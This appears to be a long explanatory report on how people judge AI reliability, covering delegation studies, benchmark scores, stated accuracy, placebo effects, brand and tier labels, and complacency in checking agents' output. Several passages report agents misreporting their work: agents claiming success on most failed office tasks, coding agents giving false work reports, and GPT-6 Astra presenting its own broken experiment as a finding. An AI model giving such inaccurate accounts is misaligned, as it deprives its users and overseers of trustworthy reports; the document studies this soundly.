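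The stronger model can answer every question that the weaker one can, so it would do at least as well on any fixed set of questions. It does worse here because the user chose different questions for it, and only when errors have serious consequences. With an agent, the user is often choosing which work to leave unchecked, and the same reasoning applies. For example, a developer who has watched an agent repair an obscure database fault may stop reading its changes to the discount rules.

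Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models, from small open ones to GPT-4. They used BERT to predict what people would believe after seeing one of a model's answers, and compared those beliefs with whether the model got another question right. If *b* is the believed chance of success, a right answer scores *b* and a wrong one scores *α*(1 − *b*), where *α* is the weight of errors relative to successes. They divided the total by the highest possible score. An *α* of 1 represents a user who acts on anything more than 50% likely to be right, and an *α* of 99 represents one who insists on 99%.

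GPT-4 scored best for the undemanding user (0.569) but worst for the demanding user (0.379), for whom Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models where they fail.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The gap between first and last place is about one percentage point, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and no real user delegated anything. When *α* is 99, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. In effect, people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. GPT-4 made fewer errors, but the score does not reflect this. The result suggests that people were no better at predicting where a stronger model would fail,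 but it does not show that they would have been better off with the weaker one.

The ranking is out of date, because GPT-4 and the models it was compared with are several generations old and current models fail on different questions. The findings about people may hold for longer, though Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change as they get to know the technology.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that the pattern arises because people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on problems that humans find hard. Their predictions fell with human difficulty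 about half as steeply as those of another group, who predicted a person's results. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

A similar habit appears when people predict what an AI would choose rather than what it can solve. In the laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants projected their own choices onto the AI and predicted other people's choices much more accurately than the AI's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) examines the consequences in theory. If a model is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others that look similar, its value depends on both its average quality and whether users can find out which tasks are which.

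### Whether experience corrects the belief

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether these errors fade with practice by having participants make 60 decisions in a row. Each time, participants gave a problem to a human or to the AI, learned whether their pick had solved it, and earned a small bonus if it had. Half of the problems were easy for humans and half were hard, and participants knew which set each problem came from. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each set. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

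After all 60 decisions, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both sets of problems when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Only 15% did when the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box" with no human traits. The best policy was found by 55% of participants with the chatbot and 73% with the black box. Most participants learned, but many did not, even though their conditions were far easier than a developer's, since the problems came in two labelled types and participants learned immediately whether each answer was right.

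Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that were equally useless. Some answers misread the question in a way a person might, and others in a way no person would. Parents' belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% further after the second kind of error than after the first, although Dewey was highly accurate overall. Experience can therefore lead users to overestimate or underestimate a model, depending on which successes and failures they see.

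A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that experienced professionals can also misjudge what AI does for them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. For each of the 246 real tasks the programmers listed, the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude models of the time.

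Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers misjudged the difference AI made even though their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time those tasks took. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to like a tool but may be easy to mistake for speed.

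The trial measured developers' beliefs about their own speed, not about the model's accuracy. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They seem to have known that the output needed work but to have underestimated how much time the whole process took. The trial is therefore not evidence that people who overrate AI check it too little.

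The slowdown is also specific to those tools and those projects, which were large, old and very familiar to the developers. METR (2025) is more confident that people misjudge AI's speedup than that AI slows developers down. It then repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both margins of error include no change. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks from the study for that reason. METR therefore thinks the real speedup is probably larger. If so, the optimism of early 2025 is closer to the truth now, but mainly because the tools have improved rather than because users have learned to judge them.

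Users may judge their gains from AI more accurately if they know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR (2026) leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap and adjusted for it, but they may also have overcorrected or do different work. Nobody measured the respondents' output. Of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains.

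None of this evidence shows how people form a first impression of an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try Operator, OpenAI's agent for working in a web browser, or Manus, a general-purpose agent. Each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday, making slides or budgeting $2,000 for their own development.

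Participants worked out what an agent could do by trial and error, and what they learned was specific to the task they were doing. They had little idea what the agent could do because a plain chat box gives few clues. Some broke the job into small steps, while others wrote long instructions, hoping to get everything right the first time. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". One participant who was making slides expected to supply the material and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Most participants were impressed with the agent even when they could not finish the task, though its novelty may have contributed.

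Participants could be impressed by the agent without trusting it. Some refused to give it their account passwords, and one who praised its work said they would still plan a trip by hand first and then compare. These remarks come from a small group, most of whom used generative AI often, but they concern real agents.

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error. Operator often froze without a message, and many users did not realise anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. When users miss an error or blame it on something else, it gives them no reason to think less of the agent.

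## Benchmark scores and stated accuracy

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it listed chores the model could take over, such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. It also reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for operating a computer, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who updates customer records for a living might conclude that the new model needs less supervision. That conclusion depends on four steps:

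1. The score measures how well the model does the benchmark's tasks.
2. The model will do about as well on my task.
3. Its error rate on my task is therefore low.
4. So I can check its work less.

### What a score measures

The same model can get different scores on the same questions. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributes the gap to differences in settings, which the people who run benchmarks often don't publish.

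Some benchmarks are also badly made. In a review described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. Developers sometimes train a model towards a benchmark, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare to coaching a student specifically for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

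Benchmark scores can also be too low. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one benchmark that at first gave models an hour for projects that had taken freelancers 29 hours on average.

Even an accurate overall score may hide how well a model performs at the skill a user cares about. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A developer who chose by the overall number would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. These gaps are small, though, and Epoch's own figure for Fable 5.1 was 166 in Mantell and Stewart's newsletter.

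### Whether the ability carries over to the user's task

Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work. In the three benchmarks of paid work that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the model gets a single set of instructions and hands in a finished product without being able to ask the client questions. The tasks also leave out a company's general policies. In the online shop example, the agent had to know that the shop applies both discounts to the full price. A benchmark's instructions would probably have included that rule, but a busy developer might leave it out.

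Results differ widely even among benchmarks of professional work. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on tasks from banking, consulting and law that take people about two hours, and 4% on freelance projects, mostly in multimedia, that take them several days.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes the test closest to the shop's situation, a benchmark built on private code licensed from companies. Its tasks include getting billing right and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1, which had the higher software engineering score in Lee's comparison, resolved 38.8%, a rough figure because there were only ten tasks.

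Epoch has also compared index scores with models' performance on its own work, judged by its own standards. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for the next versions. The two models roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Neither met the standard for an employee. The two needed different amounts of correction at Epoch, though someone relying on the index would have expected them to need about the same.

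The comparison is good evidence that equal scores don't guarantee equal performance on a given job. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, because it covers one small organisation. October had so few tasks that one complete failure in place of a complete success would move the average by about nine points.

Another benchmark of professional work ranks the models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design. They also judged it bad at software engineering, so the shop's developer should give this ranking little weight.

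Epoch's staff found one task, making basic charts, that Fable 5.1 could do acceptably at the first attempt most of the time, so they removed it from the test and now partly automate it. They had good reason to rely on the model for this, since they had tried it on that task.

### From a low error rate to less checking

A benchmark score can differ from a success rate. In Epoch's October test, a model could meet 65% of the requirements and still fail every task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if a human employee had submitted it. A user who took the 65% score to mean a 35% error rate would have been far too optimistic, since the error rate by that standard was 100%.

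A model's rank is even less informative, because the best model available may still fail most of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a record of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects on which Opus 4.6 had scored 4%. That was nearly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%, but Fable 5 still fell short of the human professional on about 84% of the projects.

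Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark rises from 90% to 95%, and the shop's discount fixes are exactly as hard as the benchmark's tasks. The error rate on those fixes falls from 10% to 5%, just below the 5.6% threshold under which the developer's ten-minute check is no longer worthwhile, so skipping the check is reasonable. Skipping it would not be reasonable if the true error rate on the shop's code were 8%, or for the checkout rewrite, where the threshold was 2.1%.

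When users check an agent's work less, they often switch to an easier check, such as reading the agent's report and skipping the diff. A success rate doesn't show how many failures that check would catch. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers office tasks that span several apps. In one analysis, Claude Opus had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. A user who relied on the reports would have caught at most 28%, 16% and 9% of the failures, respectively. Zapier is a vendor reporting on its own benchmark, and newer models may do better, but the problem resembles the false work reports that Yang and colleagues found among coding agents.

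Some errors are hard to catch even in a detailed report. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, an error that readers could find only by examining the experiment's set-up.

### How stated accuracy affects reliance

Experiments can test whether people make this inference, whether or not it is sound. Most of these experiments use simple prediction models. Researchers distinguish a system's stated accuracy, which they tell people, from its observed accuracy, which people see for themselves.

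*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) asked people recruited online to read about the two people on each of 40 speed dates and predict whether one would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 dates, a screen showed them how accurate they and the model had been.

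In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions. The researchers did this without deception by building four models that had those accuracies but gave the same predictions for all 40 dates.

Participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who were told 60% or 70%, or were given no figure. The main measure was how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Before the feedback screen, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation between participants in how often they switched. After they saw that the model had been right 80% of the time, stated accuracy explained 1.4%. For participants' own ratings of trust, it explained 4.9% before the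 feedback and 0.8% after.

Two further experiments varied what participants saw of the model's performance.

| Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of stated accuracy after feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller, but still present |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Present at 100%, not detectable at 55% |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Present at every level |

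The results for an observed accuracy of 55% seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too narrow to produce a detectable effect, while the gap between 50% and 90% was wide enough. In the third experiment, observed accuracy also affected trust, regardless of stated accuracy. All participants saw the same predictions in the second half, but those who had seen the model do better in the first half followed it more.

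A stated accuracy figure can reasonably still matter after people have seen how the model performs, because 20 predictions are a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a participant who had heard 90% and then saw 80% had no strong reason to discard the stated figure.

One result from the first experiment is harder to defend. Agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, including people who had been told the model was 95% accurate and had just seen it score 80%. Yin and colleagues think participants were comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of them had done as well as the model. This came from an exploratory analysis, and it had an exception. When the stated accuracy was 90% and the observed accuracy 55%, people who had done worse than the model did not start following it more. If users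 of agents make the same comparison, a developer who could not have fixed a bug unaided might be satisfied with an agent that falls well short of its advertised score.

Other experiments confirm that people respond to observed accuracy. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, a 2019 experiment, participants used classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%. They followed the more accurate classifiers more, regardless of how good the explanations were. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also showed people a model's confidence in each prediction. Whether people followed the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on this confidence.

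### Whether people understand the number

Telling users a model's accuracy can increase their reliance on it even when the accuracy is poor. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of a machine's predictions. They followed the predictions more when told that the machine was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, than when told nothing about its accuracy. Expressing the 50% as a frequency, such as five times in ten, removed almost all of this increase.

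Stating a model's accuracy does not always increase trust. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) also studied deceptive reviews and found that adding guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust in the machine.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people make better decisions when they better understand an AI system's accuracy. Participants predicted the outcomes of loan applications with an AI's advice. Some saw the system's stated accuracy, and some of those also saw an analogy to a more familiar kind of prediction. The analogies did not help people follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Overall accuracy does not show which individual predictions are wrong. He and colleagues suggest that participants overestimated their own ability at the task.

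### Leaderboards and the choice of model

Choosing a model and deciding how closely to check its work are separate decisions. Because a job is difficult, a developer may both pick the top model on a leaderboard and check its work more closely than usual.

Some evidence suggests that scores affect which model people choose. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, who showed people pairs of invented models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime and asked which they preferred. Stated accuracy was among the features that mattered most, along with the model's source and the amount of data behind it. But the participants only stated a preference, and they saw no ranking.

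Most of the coding agent users in Wu and colleagues' survey said they matched the model to the task, but they may have based their choice on price, speed or experience rather than leaderboards. No published experiment appears to have varied a model's leaderboard position and recorded which model people then used for real work.

### Language models and agents

Recent experiments with language models have mostly varied information other than benchmark scores or stated accuracy. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) gave some of its 500 participants information about the risks of using language models for health questions. This reduced their trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make them more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence. If scores have the same effect,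 a low score might make users more wary of an agent without helping them decide which of its changes to read.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) is closer to what is needed because it recorded participants' checking as well as their opinions. It logged whether they followed the links a language model gave them and whether they searched the web independently. However, the experiment varied how the model's uncertainty was displayed, and participants were answering questions rather than supervising an agent.

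No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's benchmark score and measured how much people check its work. Studies of stated accuracy are an imperfect substitute. In the study by Yin and colleagues, participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to keep it. This measured their reliance on the model, but they had nothing to inspect. They also learned exactly how often the model had been right.

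Users of agents get no such feedback screen, and the errors they see depend partly on how carefully they check. Suppose an agent makes serious errors in 10 of 100 fixes. A developer whose checks catch 60% of the errors will find six. Another developer, reassured by a high score, checks nothing and notices only the two that customers complain about. To the second developer, the agent appears to be 98% accurate, when its true accuracy is 90%. In the experiments, experience weakened the effect of the stated accuracy. For an agent's user, a high score could instead lead to less checking, so the user sees fewer errors and the score seems to be confirmed.

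## Model names, brands, paid tiers and new releases

Users who have never looked up a benchmark score still see a model's name, its maker's brand and whether it costs money, and any of these could reassure them as a high score might. The effect is hard to measure in ordinary use because people who choose a flagship model may also be more experienced, give it harder jobs and run it under looser settings, and they probably get better work from it.

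Suppose a company finds that its developers spend 9 minutes checking each change from a small model and 4 minutes checking each change from the flagship. To learn how much of that gap comes from the name, the company would have to swap the names on some of the work and hand out all four combinations at random. With invented results, it might look like this:

| Name shown | Small model did the work | Flagship did the work |
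| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Flagship | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

Here the name accounts for three minutes of the five-minute difference, and the better work accounts for the other two. The company's ordinary records contain only the 9- and 4-minute figures, so they can't show this split. Assigning developers to models at random would remove differences between the developers, but the name and the work would still change together. Isolating the effect of the name requires changing the name while keeping the work the same.

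### Believing in help that does not exist

Placebo studies change only what people are told. Researchers tell some people that an AI is helping them when no AI is running, then compare their expectations and results with those of people who expect no help.

In the first experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), 255 participants (after exclusions) worked on the same 20 word-unscrambling puzzles. Some were told that an AI would adjust the difficulty to their mistakes, others that it would read their stress through a webcam, and the rest expected no help. The claim about mistakes raised people's expectations and their later ratings of their own performance. The webcam claim had no significant effect on either, and all three groups solved about 70% of the puzzles.

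The second experiment repeated the webcam story with 75 people, who each did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 either way. The story raised their expectations, which made their forecasts more accurate because they had underestimated what they could do alone. Afterwards, they still thought they had done better with the AI.

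In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower people's expectations of an AI system. They told 33 people that the system was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance, and told another 31 that it had improved performance. Everyone then identified briefly flashed letters, half the time with supposed help from the AI, which did not exist. Both groups were optimistic about the AI. Participants' estimates of their score, averaged from before and after the task, were 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. The description made no reliable difference, although the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system.

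People may also have skimmed the warning. In an online follow-up with 90 participants, Kloft and colleagues gave everyone the negative description but required about half to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half expected less from the AI, averaging 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 5.1 for the others. They also no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI than without it. A warning can therefore lower expectations somewhat if people take it in, which is a reason to doubt that small print under a chat box lowers them much.

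AI labels can raise expectations even of familiar equipment. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse and a clicking task. They described the mouse as having no support, as using AI to predict movements, or as using AI to read signals from the body. On a seven-point scale, students expected a performance of about 5.6 with either kind of AI and 3.6 without it. Their speed, accuracy and reported workload did not differ measurably. Usability ratings were lowest when the mouse was said to read body signals, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

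The size of that jump in expectations depends partly on how the question was worded. Students rated how well they would do "compared to the other configurations", which invites a low rating for a mouse with no special feature. Still, nobody suspected the deception when asked, and several students described the supposedly predictive mouse as smoother or faster.

None of these participants had any AI output to check. The studies also compare AI with no AI, which is a much bigger difference than that between a small model and a flagship. An experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, which von Felten and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing reliance because it involved advice. Calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it, but not whether they took its advice.

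### The same answer under different names

Researchers have put different model names on the same answers, but the judges were AI models rather than users. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing both without names and with false names. Gemini's preference for content labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% under false names.

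Names had much less influence in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions. When the names were hidden, the judges ranked their own model's answers 1.24 positions too high on average. Revealing the names reduced this bias by 0.09 positions. The two studies' results differ too much to support a general rule even for AI judges, and people may react to names quite differently.

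*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) tested how source labels, though not model names, affect human participants' trust. One hundred participants each rated ten medical answers, some by doctors and some by an AI, under a randomly chosen label such as "Doctor". The "Doctor" label made accurate AI answers seem more trustworthy but had no detectable effect on inaccurate ones, perhaps because a label can't make up for an answer that reads badly. However, detecting an effect in one set of answers but not the other is weak evidence that the effects differ.

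A specialist name may not increase trust either. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that people trusted an "AI nurse" no more than they trusted ChatGPT.

Some researchers deliberately show participants the models' real names. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on digital circuits. They knew which model wrote each answer and chose which pairs to compare. This is closer to how people pick a model in practice, but a student who prefers Claude's answer may be responding to its content, the name or earlier experience with the model.

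There seems to be no experiment in which people inspect identical work under different model names. Researchers could plant an error in the six-line discount fix, then tell some developers that a small model wrote it and others that a flagship did. If 60% found the error under the small model's name and 45% under the flagship's, the study would need about 170 developers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

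### Free and paid Gemini

The best evidence on tiers comes from a study of programmers, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited developers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and asked them to write part of a web application that handled logins and stored each user's links. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another used the paid version, and a third worked without AI. After exclusions, each group had 53 people. The researchers scored the working programs on five aspects of security, such as whether they stored passwords safely.

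| Measure | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General trust in Gemini (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 4.76 | |
| Trust in Gemini to write secure code (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.06 | |
| Share of suggestions adopted | 57% | 56% | |
| Working programs, out of 53 | 41 | 50 | 47 |
| Average security score (0 to 5) | 2.07 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

Neither trust nor security differed significantly between the two versions. This appears to be evidence against the idea that people trust a paid model more.

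However, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. Jost and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference among three groups, but the trust comparison involves only two. The reported statistics are also consistent with a comparison of only the 91 Gemini users whose programs worked. If trust ratings varied about as much as participants' ratings of Gemini's helpfulness, the margin of error was nearly 0.6 points, so the paid version could have raised trust by about half a point or lowered it by somewhat more. The margin of error for the share of suggestions adopted was about ten percentage points.

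Exclusions could also have hidden an advantage for the paid version. Jost and colleagues excluded 14 people from the free group and 9 from the paid group for using no AI or a different AI tool. They also excluded 12 free users and 3 paid users whose programs did not work. If people who avoided Gemini or failed with it trusted it less, leaving them out raised the free group's average trust more than the paid group's.

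Participants in the paid group also used the researchers' account, so they hadn't chosen to upgrade and had no payment to justify. Only two of them mentioned the tier as a reason for trust. One wrote, "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?" The paid version ran on a different model, so it differed from the free version in both label and output. If the label raised trust while disappointing answers lowered it, average trust could be the same for both versions.

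Jost and colleagues did not measure how closely participants checked Gemini's code. They worked from the submitted programs and a questionnaire, and could not watch people prompt or test. The security score doesn't show how closely people checked, since a program can be secure because Gemini wrote it well or because the developer caught the mistakes.

The written answers show why a trust rating is a poor measure of how carefully someone checks code. Forty-one participants said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could verify them, and 24 said they verified the suggestions because they did not trust them. Two developers could therefore have checked the same code equally carefully and given opposite trust ratings.

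### What people trust in a brand

Brands are harder to study than tiers because people have usually chosen the brand they use. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Zou has a commercial interest in this market through working at Profound, which sells businesses data on how they appear in AI assistants' answers.

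Among people who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but did not use it. ChatGPT was in the top three for 54% of its non-users, and the share among its users was 24 percentage points higher. Gemini had the highest share among non-users, at 60%. Zou concludes that the less familiar brands have to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini already benefit from their makers' names.

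The survey does not fully support that conclusion, as Zou partly acknowledges, because people who trust an assistant are more likely to start using it. Suppose that 56% of people who have heard of Claude trusted it from the start, and that 58% of them went on to use it, compared with 23% of the others. A survey would then find that 76% of users and 41% of non-users trust Claude, almost exactly Zou's figures, even if nobody had changed their mind. Zou also describes the reputations of ChatGPT and Gemini as roughly matching or exceeding their users' experience, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-point gap for ChatGPT.

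How a question defines trust also matters. Zou presents trust as a matter of which company will handle people's information responsibly. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this concerns integrity and benevolence more than ability, so someone might trust Anthropic with their medical history but still check every line of code Claude writes.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and compared seven possible sources of trust, including ChatGPT's reputation and its perceived expertise. Reputation correlated weakly with trust (0.23), while expertise correlated much more strongly (0.55). When all seven ratings were analyzed together, expertise was the strongest predictor of trust and reputation added no predictive value.

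Reputation may still influence trust. If a good reputation leads students to think ChatGPT is more expert, and therefore to trust it, an analysis that holds perceived expertise constant will remove that effect. All the students also rated the same brand, so the survey can't show how much they would have trusted the same answers from a company they had never heard of.

Asking the same people to rate two brands removes some of these difficulties. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had used both domestic and foreign AI products, and had them rate DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT. Respondents rated DeepSeek only slightly higher than ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 versus 3.50 on a five-point scale). The gap was wider for emotional trust, such as willingness to share feelings and ideas (3.44 versus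 3.18).

DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT in perceived competence depended on how much people trusted the government. People with high trust rated DeepSeek 3.81 and ChatGPT 3.62, while those with low trust rated them almost the same, at 3.36 and 3.38. Trusting the government does not improve a model's answers, so this pattern suggests that people were judging more than the output. However, the two groups may have used the models for different things, and people who speak well of their government in a survey may also speak well of a domestic product. The effect on perceived competence is also small, and the survey measured only attitudes.

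### When the model behind the name changes

A brand can stay the same while the model behind it changes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it replaced ChatGPT's menu of models with a router, software that sends each request to either a quick model or a slower one that reasons at length. Users saw the same name whichever model answered. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the failure had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

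Many users complained, some about errors and some because they missed the conversational style of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had removed and soon restored for paying customers. The complaints therefore reflect both how capable users thought the models were and how much they liked them, and don't show whether anyone checked the answers more closely.

Hidden routing makes it harder to decide what to check. For example, the shop's developer might send 90 discount fixes to a service that passes 60 of them to a quick model with a 12% error rate and 30 to a slower one with a 3% error rate. The average error rate is 9%, above the 5.6% threshold at which the ten-minute check becomes worthwhile, so the developer should check all 90. If the service showed which model had done each fix, the developer could check only the 60 from the quick model and save five hours. The 30 unchecked fixes would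 contain about one error, roughly half an error more than would remain if they were checked. If the router failed and sent everything to the quick model, the error rate would rise to 12%, but the service's name would stay the same.

In early August 2025, some Claude users also began to report that its answers had become worse. In September, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure faults had intermittently lowered the quality of responses. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic's own tests had not caught the problem.

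In both cases the users were right that something had gone wrong. The cases do not show how often such complaints are right, because a company has no fault to explain when users only imagine a decline. They also do not show whether users then checked the model's output more, switched to another model or only complained.

Researchers have also done little to measure whether trust carries over from one version to the next. Surveys such as Zou's do not separate versions of Claude or ChatGPT. In Claude Code, autonomy has risen smoothly across releases. This is consistent with users carrying their habits from one model to the next, but there are other possible explanations.

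It is reasonable for some trust to carry over to a new version, because it usually shares much with the old one, but it is hard to decide how much of the old record should count. Under Laplace's rule, a developer who has seen 40 discount fixes without an error would estimate the chance of an error in the next at 1 in 42, or 2.4%, and could stop checking. If the developer counts those 40 fixes as only eight after a new release, the estimate rises to 1 in 10, and checking is worthwhile again.

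Distrust can carry over in the same way. Suppose the old version made three errors in 20 fixes, and the developer counts that full record against its successor. The new version would then need 51 consecutive error-free fixes to bring the estimated error rate below the 5.6% threshold, compared with 17 if the developer started afresh. If the new version is much better, most of those extra checks are wasted.

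## Why people check reliable systems less

A model's name and price shape users' expectations before they see its work. After a few months of use, they can also judge it by its record. Suppose the shop's developer reads all 20 changes that the agent makes each week and catches 60% of the serious errors. If the model makes a serious error in 10% of its changes, the developer finds slightly more than one a week. If the rate is 1%, the developer finds one about every eight weeks, after reading about 160 changes. With customers writing in and other features late, the developer starts to skim and misses the next serious error.

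People check a reliable system less because they seldom find errors when they look. They shift their attention to work that visibly needs it, sometimes without deciding to, and miss the rare error. Researchers who study automation call it complacency when people monitor an automated system less than its actual reliability justifies.

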